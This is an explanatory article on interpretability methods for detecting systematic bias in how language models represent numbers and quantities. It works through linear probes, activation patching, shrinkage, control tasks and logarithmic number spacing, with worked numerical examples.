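# Can interpretability probes detect systematically biased representations of magnitude?

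## Probes, magnitudes and kinds of error

When a language model reads the numeral "580", it converts the text into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, want to know what these lists represent. They may represent 580, a larger number such as 700, or only a rough size such as "a few hundred". To find out, researchers usually use a probe, a small statistical model trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. Probes recover numbers from language models fairly well. It is much less clear whether they can also reveal that a network represents numbers with a systematic error.

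Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models, all small by current standards, answered between 50 and 70 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50. The same models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. They may represent 5.7 × 10² as too large, or they may represent it correctly but fail to use that representation when answering. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, so researchers examine the models' internal representations to distinguish them.

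### Hidden states and linear probes

Current language models are transformers, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain plainly in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation or fragments ("unhappiness" can become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and maps each token to a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates every vector, mixing in information from earlier text. The vector computed for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models studied in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries, none of which is assigned a meaning beforehand.

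Numerals do not always fit into one token. Llama 3 has a single token for 25 of the 26 numbers that Cacioli tested, while Mistral, a model of similar size, splits numbers into digits. When a numeral spans several tokens, researchers usually take the hidden state at the last one, by which point the network has processed the whole numeral.

A linear probe turns that hidden state into a single number:

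prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results. To find w and b, researchers collect hidden states for many numerals whose values they know. They then use least squares, which means choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values. Finally, they test the probe on held-out examples, which they did not use for fitting.

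Yuchi and colleagues split 11,200 pairs of numerals into 8,000 for fitting, 1,600 for choosing the best layer and other settings, and 1,600 for the final test. Their probe predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, so its target for 580 was about 9.18. On that scale, an error of a given size is the same percentage error whether the number is 58 or 58,000. They also added a small penalty for large weights (ridge regression), a common way to reduce overfitting.

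The difference between a prediction and the true value is the residual: prediction minus truth, so that a positive residual means the probe read too high. R² condenses all the residuals into one score:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

R² measures the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for, and a perfect score is 1. If a probe predicts 110, 190 and 300 for the numbers 100, 200 and 300, the residuals are +10, −10 and 0, and their squares sum to 200. The true values lie 100, 0 and 100 from their mean, and the squares of these distances sum to 20,000. R² is therefore 1 − 200/20,000, or 0.99.

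For Mistral-7B, Yuchi and colleagues report an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3 percent on their constructed questions. On numbers in scientific papers, the R² was 0.51 and the median error was about 19 percent. For a number like 580, these median errors amount to about 13 on the constructed questions and about 110 on the scientific papers.

A single score does not show the pattern of the residuals, which is what matters for studying bias. Suppose the readings were 120, 240 and 360, each exactly 20 percent too high. The formula above gives 0.72. Some researchers instead compute R² as the squared correlation between predictions and true values, which gives 1 for the same readings because they are exactly proportional to the true values. The two methods agree for a least-squares fit on its own training data but can differ elsewhere.

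### Noise, compression and two sorts of bias

Readings can go astray in four ways that a summary score tends to blur together.

| Kind of error | What happens to a true value of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Four readings give 93, 108, 97 and 102, with an average of 100. |
| Compression | The step from 100 to 110 takes up about a seventh of the room that the step from 10 to 20 does. |
| Uniform bias | It reads as 120 in every sentence, just as 50 reads as 60 and 200 as 240. |
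| Context-dependent bias | It reads as 100 when the text has "100" and as 120 when the text has "1.0 × 10²". |

Averaging many readings removes noise but not a uniform bias. Because a uniform bias follows one rule, a single correction removes it from every reading.

Compression differs from the other kinds of error because it concerns the spacing between values and need not make any value wrong. A slide rule has logarithmic spacing, which the figures in the table also assume, so its large numbers are closer together. An engineer who knows the scale reads it correctly, but someone who assumes even spacing will misread it. Compression also makes large values less precise. If noise shifts the network's states by the same amount everywhere, a shift that turns 10 into 11 turns 100 into 110.

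Context-dependent bias is easy to mistake for noise. If a network represents 100 as 120 in half of its contexts and as 80 in the other half, the average residual is zero and the scatter looks random until a researcher sorts the readings by context. To do that, the researcher has to guess which feature of the context matters, such as notation, units or neighbouring words.

Differences between hidden states can just as easily be mistaken for bias. Cacioli found that models had different hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", and that the hidden states for equal quantities in different units were less similar than those for different quantities in the same unit. This doesn't show that the models misjudge either duration, because a hidden state also encodes the unit and the wording, and the two states may differ in those while encoding the same length of time. Evidence of bias would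 be a probe reading one duration as longer than the other.

### Where the error lies

Suppose that researchers fit a probe on one set of texts, apply it to a new set, and get 120 for the token "100". This error has three possible causes. One is that the hidden state itself is wrong because the network has represented 100 the way it normally represents 120, in which case every later layer works from the wrong value.

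One possible source of error is the later layers. The hidden state may hold the correct number while later layers misprocess it or fail to use it, so a good probe returns the correct number but the model still gives a wrong answer. Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar case outside arithmetic. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that separated true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy, and Keller and Eisenmann conclude that an incorrect answer does not always mean that the model was unable to determine the correct one. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own probes: "Probing reveals representation, not usage."

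A misleading result can also come from the probe itself. Cacioli fitted a probe to 26 numbers using hidden states with 4,096 entries, and got an R² of 1.0 at every layer. With thousands of adjustable weights and only 26 values to match, some combination of weights will almost always fit, and would fit about as well if the values were shuffled. Cacioli calls the fit degenerate for the purpose of choosing a layer, and required separate evidence that the main axis of variation among the hidden states followed the logarithm of the number. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) reviews the argument that a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise its task whatever the network contains, so that a high score reflects the probe more than the network. This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes.

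A probe can also be too rigid. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) compares four probes on number embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. A probe built from sine waves consistently beat the linear one. The part of the linear probe's error that the sine-wave probe removed came from the linear probe, not the network. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also adds a circular probe, which projects the hidden state onto a plane and outputs the angle.

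The transfer test of Yuchi and colleagues shows how a probe's errors could be mistaken for context-dependent bias in the network. A probe trained on ordinary decimals dropped to an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation dropped to 0.34 on decimals. But a probe trained on both notations together scored above 0.998, so one set of weights can read both kinds of numeral correctly. Yuchi and colleagues explain that the single-notation probes were underdetermined, meaning that training had produced other weights that happened to work for the numerals in their training data.

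### Testing use with activation patching

A probe cannot show what later layers do with a hidden state, so researchers intervene on the network. In activation patching, they replace part of its internal activity during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark that the model was using.

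With numbers, one could replace the hidden state for "300" in "Is 300 more than 400?" with the state for "580" from "Is 580 more than 400?" If the answer flips from no to yes, the later layers get the number's size from that state. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) applies this logic to multi-step arithmetic, swapping in hidden states from a problem with a different answer and counting how often the output changes to that answer.

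Patching could in principle also locate a bias. Suppose a model wrongly rates 1.0 × 10² above 110 but compares plain digits correctly. A researcher could move the hidden state for "1.0 × 10²" into a question in plain digits. If the error persists, the hidden state is probably the source, whereas if it disappears, the problem may lie in how the later layers process the original question. Neither result would be conclusive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists among the main risks of patching that it moves correlated variables together and that it creates hidden states unlike any the network normally has. In this test, the patch would transfer information about the notation as well as the size.

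Some researchers shift a hidden state, while others replace it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) would reserve the term "activation patching" for replacement, but notes that usage varies. Cacioli shifts the state along the direction that the probe associates with larger numbers and records how much the model's comparisons change. At layer 5 of Llama, this shift changed the answers about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the arrangement of the numbers was most orderly, the ratio was only 1.2. The effect at layer 5 was just 2.8 percentage points, and the direction came from the degenerate probe with 26 values, so this is weak evidence about where the model compares numbers. Still, the results suggest that a probe can read a hidden state very well even when that state makes little difference to the answer.

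A null result is weaker still. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that inserting activations from a correct run into a faulty one tests whether they suffice to restore the behaviour, while inserting faulty activations into a correct run tests whether the behaviour needs them. The two tests can disagree, for instance when a backup component takes over from the one that the researcher has disturbed. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put the disagreement into a formula. For a single component,

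effect in the "needs" test = effect in the "suffices" test + interaction

and the interaction term measures how far the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. They ranked the parts of several models by each test. On a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.51, and it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. The interaction shrinks as the two inputs become more alike, so a researcher who studies magnitudes does better to swap 580 for 590 than for 5.

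### A clock that runs ten minutes fast

Even with a sound probe and a clean intervention, a representation can carry complete information about a magnitude and still misrepresent it. A clock that is always ten minutes fast shows the wrong time, but anyone who knows about the ten minutes can work out the exact time from it.

Stepney (2012), in *stopped clock is never right*, takes the opposite view of a clock that is an hour slow, counting it as always right. Stepney treats reading off the answer as a separate step of the computation, which an owner who adds the hour has done properly. Stepney argues that the same is true of a watch that loses a minute every hour, provided that the owner adds back the correct number of minutes. The argument is a good one if the question is what information the clock carries. It also shows that "wrong" depends on a standard way of reading the dial, which the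 owner's private correction departs from.

A hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers with no built-in scale. The person fitting a probe supplies the scale by using known correct answers, so the probe tends to learn to correct for any constant bias in the state. The model's later layers read the same state without this help. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word "representation" for internal states that stand for something, rather than applying it to any pattern of activity. He gives the example of a thermostat, a very simple system with a state that represents the temperature as 60 degrees. If the room is at 55, that state is wrong, even if it rises and falls accurately with the room's temperature. Philosophers disagree about what makes the state represent 60 rather than 55.

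A probe with a median error of 2.3 percent is strong evidence that the hidden state of a model reading "580" carries more precise information than "a few hundred", at least on the kind of question that Yuchi and colleagues constructed. It does not show whether the model treats the number as 580 or 700, because a probe fitted to the true values would still return 580 if the network treated every number as a fifth larger than it is.

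## What a fitted probe hides and what it adds

Fitting a probe can make a bias disappear completely, and an invented example with easy numbers shows how. A language model reads passages of text, and one part of its hidden state, z, holds an estimate of how many words the passage contains. If the true number is x, the network stores

z = 1.2x + 3

For a passage of 50 words z is 63, and for 100 words it is 123. The later layers use z as the word count without correcting it, so when a user asks for the length of the 50-word passage, the model answers 63. Because the bias is uniform, a longer passage always has a larger z, and the model would still rank any two passages correctly. A test made up only of comparisons would miss the error.

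A researcher who does not know the rule now fits a linear probe, using passages whose words someone has counted. Here least squares finds a perfect fit:

prediction = (z − 3) / 1.2

The probe's weight is about 0.83 and its constant is −2.5. It returns 50 for the 50-word passage and 100 for the 100-word one, every residual is zero, and R² is 1. The researcher could fairly conclude that the hidden state encodes the exact length of every passage, even though the model's answer for the 50-word passage is still 63.

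The probe's coefficients are the inverse of the network's rule, but a researcher can't read the bias from them because a hidden state has no units. The researcher would find a weight of 0.83 whether the network's lengths were biased or stored correctly in a unit slightly smaller than a word.

A probe that can fit curves can also correct for a curved rule. Suppose that z = x²/100, so that lengths of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 become 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. A linear probe fitted to these five values gives estimates about 8 too high at 20, 6 too low at 60 and 5 too high at 100, with an R² of 0.96. A more flexible probe would learn to take the square root of z and multiply by 10, which would leave no residuals. Under any strictly increasing rule, no two lengths share a value of z, so a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn to recover the length.

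Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Conditional probing* that if a probe may be any function, two representations are equally useful whenever a reversible one-to-one mapping (a bijection) relates them. In their example, a system that gives every sentence its own arbitrary integer carries as much information, in the technical sense, as the rich vectors of a language model. They treat a probe's form as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property. On that view, the linear probe's errors of +8, −6 and +5 count against the hypothesis that z rises in a straight line with length. These errors do not show that the network gets length wrong, because its later layers may recover length by taking the square root. The same caution applies to the logarithmic number line.

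A probe cannot recover information that the network has lost. If the network represents passages of 50 and 60 words with the same value, a probe fitted by least squares can at best return their average, which is 55 if both lengths are equally common.

### A second context

The same model also reads lists, and for lists the rule is different:

z = 1.2x + 9

A 50-word list gives a z of 69. If the researcher freezes the probe fitted on prose and applies it to this list, it returns (69 − 3)/1.2 = 55. Because z is 6 higher for a list than for prose of the same length, the frozen probe overestimates the length of every list by 6/1.2 = 5 words. If the researcher fits a new probe on lists, it learns (z − 9)/1.2 and returns the correct length of 50.

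| True length | z in prose | z in lists | Frozen prose probe on lists | Probe refitted on lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| 50 | 63 | 69 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 123 | 129 | 105 | 100 |

The frozen probe shows only the difference in bias between prose and lists. The model overestimates the 50-word list by 19 words, but the probe shows just 5 of them because its fit already corrects for the bias that prose and lists share.

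Training one probe on prose and lists together might look like a fair compromise. What it returns depends on what else the hidden state contains. If z were the only thing available, the probe would have to split the difference, reading a 50-word passage as about 47.5 in prose and about 52.5 in a list. A real hidden state very probably also records that the text is a list. Let c stand for this record, with c = 1 for lists and c = 0 for prose. The probe can then learn

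prediction = (z − 3 − 6c) / 1.2

which is still a weighted sum plus a constant, and which returns 50 in both contexts. The joint probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on decimals and scientific notation may owe part of its success to a correction of this sort, which the model's later layers need not apply.

### Leakage from another feature

In the table, the reading of 55 comes from a real shift in z, which is built into the example. With a real network, the researcher sees only the 55, which could also come from the weight the probe gives to line breaks. In prose, passages with many line breaks tend to be long, so if z is at all noisy, a least-squares fit can predict length better by giving some weight to whatever part of the hidden state records line breaks. Lists are full of line breaks, so the frozen probe will then give higher readings for them even if the model's estimate of their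 length has not changed.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how strongly a probe can depend on incidental wording. Noël studied probes that try to detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it. He wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. For each of the 36 pairs, he wrapped the same task text in both wordings and used the difference between the average hidden states as the probe's direction. Directions from the same pair, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions from different pairs, where 1 means that the directions coincide and 0 that they are at right angles.

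Noël worked with small models and a yes-or-no property, so the figures do not carry over to magnitudes, but the remedy of using more wordings does. Adding wordings improved Noël's measurement, while adding tasks hardly helped. A researcher studying word counts could fit the prose probe on several styles of prose and measure how much its estimate for a 50-word passage varies between them. A shift of 5 words on lists would mean little if the estimate already varied by 4 words between news reports and letters.

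Activation patching can separate leakage from a real shift, but the researcher first has to measure how a real shift changes the model's answer. To do this, they replace the hidden state of a 50-word prose passage with that of a 55-word prose passage that has the same number of line breaks. In the invented model, the answer rises from 63 to 69. They then replace the hidden state of the 50-word prose passage with that of a 50-word list. The frozen probe's reading rises by 5 whether the cause is leakage or a real shift. If the model's answer again rises to 69, the shift is in the estimate that the model uses. If the answer stays at 63, the probe was probably responding to line breaks.

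An answer of 63 has one other possible explanation. The new state also carries the information that the text is a list, and the later layers of a real network might use it to subtract the extra 6. To rule this out, the researcher moves the prose state only along the direction that separates 50 words from 55 within prose, by the difference between the list and the prose passage along that direction. A real shift in z should now raise the answer, because the formatting information is unchanged and the later layers have no formatting cue to correct for it.

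### Shrinkage towards the mean

A probe can hide a bias or pick up a stray feature. Fitting it by least squares also creates a pattern that looks very much like the bias of a network that overestimates small quantities and underestimates large ones.

Write p for the probe's predictions and r for the residuals p − x. On the data used for fitting, least squares leaves r uncorrelated with p. If the two were correlated, rescaling the predictions would reduce the errors further, and the fit would not be the best one. It follows that the covariance of p with x equals the variance of p (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the covariance measures how far two quantities vary together). The slope of a line through the predictions, plotted against the true values, is then

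slope = Cov(p, x) / Var(x) = Var(p) / Var(x) = R²

The last step holds because Var(x) is the sum of Var(p) and Var(r), and R² is the share that belongs to p.

Suppose a probe has an R² of 0.64 and the passages have a mean length of 50 words. Passages of 60 words are 10 above the mean, but the probe's predictions for them average only 6.4 above it, at 56.4. Its predictions for passages of 40 words average 43.6. Noise in the hidden states is enough to produce this shift toward the mean, even if the states contain no systematic error in that direction.

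This problem arises constantly when researchers estimate people's ages from brain scans. *Mind the gap* (De Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, 2022) explains it with an extreme case. If the scans carried no information about age, the safest prediction for everyone would be the group's average age, which is too old for the young and too young for the old. As the scans become more informative, the predictions move from that average towards the true ages but never fully reach them. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, a study of participants aged 7 to 20, the slope of predicted on true age was 0.77 and R² was 0.76, close to the equality derived above. The fitted line has an intercept of 3.16 years, so it gives a predicted age of about 8.6 for a 7-year-old and about 18.6 for a 20-year-old.

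The same thing happens on a logarithmic scale. Yuchi and colleagues found an R² of 0.51 on numbers from scientific papers. A least-squares probe fitted on those numbers with that R² would estimate a value four times the typical size as only about twice the typical size. A reader could easily mistake this for compression in the network.

One way to distinguish shrinkage from a bias in the network is to change the range of the training data. Shrinkage pulls predictions towards the training mean. With an R² of 0.64, a probe reads a 50-word passage as about 43 words if the training passages average 30 words, and as about 57 if they average 70. A bias in the network should not change sign in this way. The two training sets should have equally wide ranges, because R² depends on the range. De Lange and colleagues found lower values in groups with a narrower spread of ages. Another check is to sort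 the passages by predicted length instead of true length. Passages that a least-squares probe reads as 56.4 words should have an average true length of about 56.4, so the pattern disappears when the researcher plots true length against predicted length.

Corrections for this bias exist, but they need care. *White matter brain age as a biomarker of cerebrovascular burden* fits a line to predictions against true ages in held-out people, then subtracts the intercept from each prediction and divides by the slope. In the example, the intercept is 18 and the slope is 0.64, so a prediction of 56.4 becomes (56.4 − 18)/0.64 = 60. Dividing by 0.64 also increases the random errors by more than half. Another common correction subtracts the fitted line from each prediction and adds back the person's true age. De Lange and colleagues show that this can make a poor model look accurate. When the scans carry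 no information, the fitted line is flat and every prediction lies on it, so subtracting the line leaves only the true age that the correction added. The same correction would make a probe look excellent on any network.

### Converting back from logarithms

Many probes of magnitude, including the one by Yuchi and colleagues, predict the logarithm of a number, and the researcher then converts the prediction back. When the hidden state does not fully determine the number, the converted value is lower than the average of the possible numbers.

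Suppose that a certain hidden state occurs equally often for 50 and for 200. Least squares predicts the average of their logarithms, which converts back to 100, while the average of 50 and 200 is 125. So the probe underestimates the mean by a fifth, though 100 is a perfectly good midpoint on the logarithmic scale. Igelmann, Pauly and Viechtbauer (2026), in *Back-transformations in random-effects meta-analysis*, discuss the same effect in medical statistics, where it leads researchers to report a median as if it were a mean. If the values are normally distributed around μ in natural logarithms with variance σ², then

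median = exp(μ), mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

With μ = 0.58 and a variance of 0.041, their worked example gives a median of 1.79 and a mean of 1.82.

For a precise probe, the difference between the mean and the converted prediction is negligible. If the errors were normal on the log scale, the median error of 2.3 percent on Yuchi and colleagues' constructed questions would put the mean less than a tenth of a percent above the converted prediction, and the median error of 19 percent on scientific papers would put it about 3 percent above. If σ corresponded to a factor of two, the mean would be 27 percent above, which is as large as many biases a researcher might hope to find.

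Economists correct for the gap by multiplying every converted prediction by a constant called a smearing factor. *Evaluating the administration costs of biologic drugs* uses exp(σ²/2) when the errors are normal and other estimates when they are not. Igelmann and colleagues are wary of such corrections for logarithms because a small error in the estimated variance can change the result a lot. They usually prefer to keep the converted value and call it a median. For a probe, it is probably safest to look for bias on the scale used for fitting, where the residuals average zero unless something else has gone wrong.

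### Control tasks and surplus weights

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score could come from this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, they reasoned that a probe could predict them only by memorising which label went with each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

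Their linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe was about as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3 percent, but it also reached 92.8 percent on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy, at 97.2 percent against 96.6, but lower selectivity, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer were relying more on the identity of the word. Shrinking the neural probe to ten hidden units improved its selectivity, as did penalising large weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the input during training, did not reliably improve it.

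A control task for magnitudes would give each numeral a fixed random value, such as 37 for "580" and 912 for "581". A probe that fits these values as well as the real ones may be memorising a value for each numeral. Hewitt and Liang point out that memorising can succeed only on words that also occur in the training set, so testing the probe on numbers that never appeared in training should help guard against it.

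Memorising becomes trivial when a hidden state has more entries than the researcher has examples, as in Cacioli's degenerate probe. Each example is one equation that the weights must satisfy, and with far fewer equations than weights there are usually infinitely many solutions. This matters for bias because solutions that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere. In the example with prose and lists, the record c is zero in every prose passage, so

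prediction = (z − 3) / 1.2 + k · c

fits the prose perfectly whatever number k is. On a 50-word list, where c is 1, the reading is 55 if k is 0, 50 if k is −5 and 58 if k is 3. The training data cannot decide between these. A ridge penalty picks k = 0 because it prefers small weights, and the frozen probe's reading of 55 then rests on that preference. With thousands of surplus weights there are thousands of such choices, and a different context can bring any of them into play. More examples than entries, drawn from varied texts, would remove most of this freedom.

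Later researchers accepted that probes need a baseline but disputed Hewitt and Liang's choice. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one fixed label, so the best possible model is one that only memorises. They propose control functions instead, which compare the full representation with a version that has had information deliberately removed, such as the word without its sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had found the opposite. The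 measure assumes that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels, but it can if it encodes which word it represents.

Hewitt and colleagues later recommended conditional probing. The researcher trains one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the hidden state, and credits the hidden state only with the improvement. In the word-count example, a sensible baseline would be the position of the last token, which is almost enough to infer the length. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, advise running probes of varying complexity and distrusting any gain in accuracy that comes with a drop in selectivity. Noël adds a comparison with a direction that carries no information about the property, scored in the same way as the real one.

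These precautions protect against finding information that a network does not have, but not against overlooking a bias. The probe (z − 3)/1.2 has one weight and one constant and could not memorise a list of random values, yet it turns 63 into 50, which removes the bias from its output.

### "Aware" and "unaware" decoders

Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem before anyone probed a language model. After someone watches movement in one direction for a while, their neurons change and other movements appear to veer away from that direction. In *Is the Homunculus "Aware" of Sensory Adaptation?*, Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009) asked what kind of readout would connect the neural change to the biased perception.

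In a simulation of 100 neurons, each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred direction of movement. Exposure to movement at 0 degrees reduces the responses of neurons that prefer directions near 0, by up to 85 percent. When a movement at 30 degrees follows, the neurons that prefer directions nearer to 0 respond less than usual, while those that prefer 60 degrees respond almost normally. The peak of activity therefore moves away from 0.

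Seriès and colleagues then compared two decoders, procedures that turn all the neurons' activity into one estimated direction. Both return the direction that makes the observed activity most probable. The "aware" decoder calculates that probability from how the neurons respond after adaptation, and the "unaware" decoder from how they responded before. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the aware decoder was unbiased, while the unaware decoder put the movement too far from 0, much as people do. After people look at a high-contrast pattern, other patterns seem fainter to them, and in simulations of visual contrast only the unaware decoder predicted this.

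A refitted probe is an aware decoder, so it measures what a reader who knows about the change could learn from the activity. A frozen probe is an unaware decoder, and it comes closer to what the person perceives if the brain's own readout stays fixed. Seriès and colleagues also mention that the neurons' activity might carry a sign of the adaptation, so a decoder could become aware without outside help. The record c plays the same role in the list example.

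The parallel supports frozen probes as a tool, though less firmly than it may appear. Seriès and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot uniquely identify the source of the perceptual bias. A fully aware decoder can still be biased if it reads from few neurons or favours values that were common in the past. Restricting a decoder to weighted sums can also leave it biased. Their best linear decoder still had a bias of about one degree when refitted after adaptation. *Population adaptation in efficient balanced networks* likewise treats a fixed readout in later brain areas as one possibility among others.

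A later study gives stronger reason to doubt that a frozen reading is a guide to behaviour. In *Attractive serial dependence overcomes repulsive neuronal adaptation*, people judged the orientations of successive patterns while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Orientations decoded from the visual cortex were biased away from the previous pattern, but people's answers were biased towards it. The study's explanation is that later regions use the visual cortex's output to produce the response, so the early bias need not carry over to the answers. A probe on a middle layer of a language model could likewise be wrong about the model's answers, even about the direction of their error.

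### Comparisons that can reveal bias

Any single fitted probe can absorb a bias, so detecting one requires comparing two readings. The comparison that takes the least work is between a probe fitted in one context and then frozen, and a probe refitted in the other. If the true value in a list is 50, and the frozen probe outputs 55 while the refitted probe outputs 50, the information is intact but its encoding has moved. The researcher still has to rule out leakage and surplus weights, and the comparison cannot detect a bias that both contexts share.

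Comparing probes trained on different labels reveals a shared bias. A truth-labelled probe learns to predict the correct length, and an output-labelled probe learns to predict the length the model gives. Several experiments on language models have used output labels. In the example, the two probes return 50 and 63 for the same prose passage. The gap is 0.2x + 3, the bias that the truth-labelled probe had absorbed. The model's answers supply the scale that the hidden state lacks. But the output-labelled probe would also return 63 if the network stored the length correctly and the last layers turned 50 into 63, so the gap does not show where the error arises.

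Seriès and colleagues describe how psychologists measure bias without a probe. A person compares a pattern seen after adaptation with one seen normally, and the experimenter adjusts the normal one until the two seem equal. A researcher could similarly ask a language model whether a 50-word list is longer than prose passages of various lengths. The invented model would switch its answer at 55 words of prose. If the frozen probe also gives 55 for the list, two independent measurements agree.

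To find where the error arises, the researcher compares the probe's reading with the model's behaviour after patching. They insert the hidden state of the 50-word prose passage into runs with different questions, so that each answer depends on that state and the model cannot count the words again. One question asks for the passage's length, and another asks whether it fits into a form that allows 60 words. If the model answers 63 and also answers that the passage is too long for the form, the error is most likely in the state or in something else that both answers depend on. If it answers 63 but also answers that the passage fits, the error more likely comes from the layers that produce the length answer.

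## Logarithmic spacing of numbers in language models

Two papers from 2025 seem to contradict each other about how language models arrange numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) found that large numbers lie closer together than small ones, much as they do on a logarithmic scale. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025) read number values from hidden states with a linear probe and called the encoding linear. The disagreement matters for detecting bias because compressed spacing is easy to mistake for a systematic error. If 900 and 1,000 lie almost on top of each other while 1 and 10 lie far apart, that does not by itself show that the model underestimates 1,000.

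### Two studies and two senses of "linear"

AlQuabeh and colleagues chose numbers clustered around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They put each number into a prompt that repeats numbers on both sides of an equals sign, kept the cases where the model repeated the last number correctly, and recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign. They then reduced each hidden state to a position on a line using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most and doesn't use the numbers' values.

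They then measured how fast the gaps between neighbouring clusters grow. With even spacing, the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the gap from 100 to 1,000, so the growth factor is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the two gaps are equal and the factor is 1. A factor below 1 means the spacing is more compressed than on a logarithmic scale. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that varies most closely with the true values and so works like a linear probe.

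| Model | Rank correlation (PCA) | Growth factor (PCA) | Growth factor (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The rank correlation measures how well the order of the positions matches the order of the numbers, with 1 for a perfect match. With PCA, all six growth factors are close to 1 or below it, although Llama-3.1-8B ordered the numbers so poorly that its factor means little. With PLS, the factors indicate spacing that ranges from nearly logarithmic to even or beyond (Mistral's factor of 14.87 has a standard deviation of 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more, because PLS distorts the spacing to fit its targets. Their comparison also suggests that the spacing in a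 hidden state with thousands of entries depends on the direction measured. The direction with the most variation is not necessarily the one that later layers use.

The length of the numerals could produce a similar result. LLaMA-2 splits numerals into digits, and the number of digits rises by one with each power of ten, so a state that encoded only length would have a growth factor of about 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked this with random letter strings of matching lengths. The main direction accounted for 16 to 24 percent of the variation among letter strings, compared with 31 to 60 percent among numbers, so numbers have structure that the strings lack. But in Pythia and Mistral the letter strings were also well ordered, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and growth factors of 0.53 and 0.60, so length may account for part of the compression in those two models.

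Zhu and colleagues studied LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They wrote 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits, and fitted a ridge-regression probe to the hidden state at the last digit of each number. R² was high at every layer, but fewer than half of the probe's predictions fell within 1 percent of the true number at every layer. A small neural network probe did no better, which Zhu and colleagues took as evidence that the encoding is linear or close to it.

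In all their experiments, however, Zhu and colleagues' probe predicted the base-2 logarithm of the number rather than the number itself, because the numbers vary over too wide a range for a stable direct fit. "Linear" here means that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries gives the logarithm. The probe of Yuchi and colleagues, with its R² above 0.998, also predicted the base-2 logarithm. If a model stored log₂(x) along one direction and nothing else, a probe like Zhu and colleagues' would fit perfectly and the growth factor would be exactly 1. The two papers are therefore compatible, and most of the apparent dispute comes from the word "linear".

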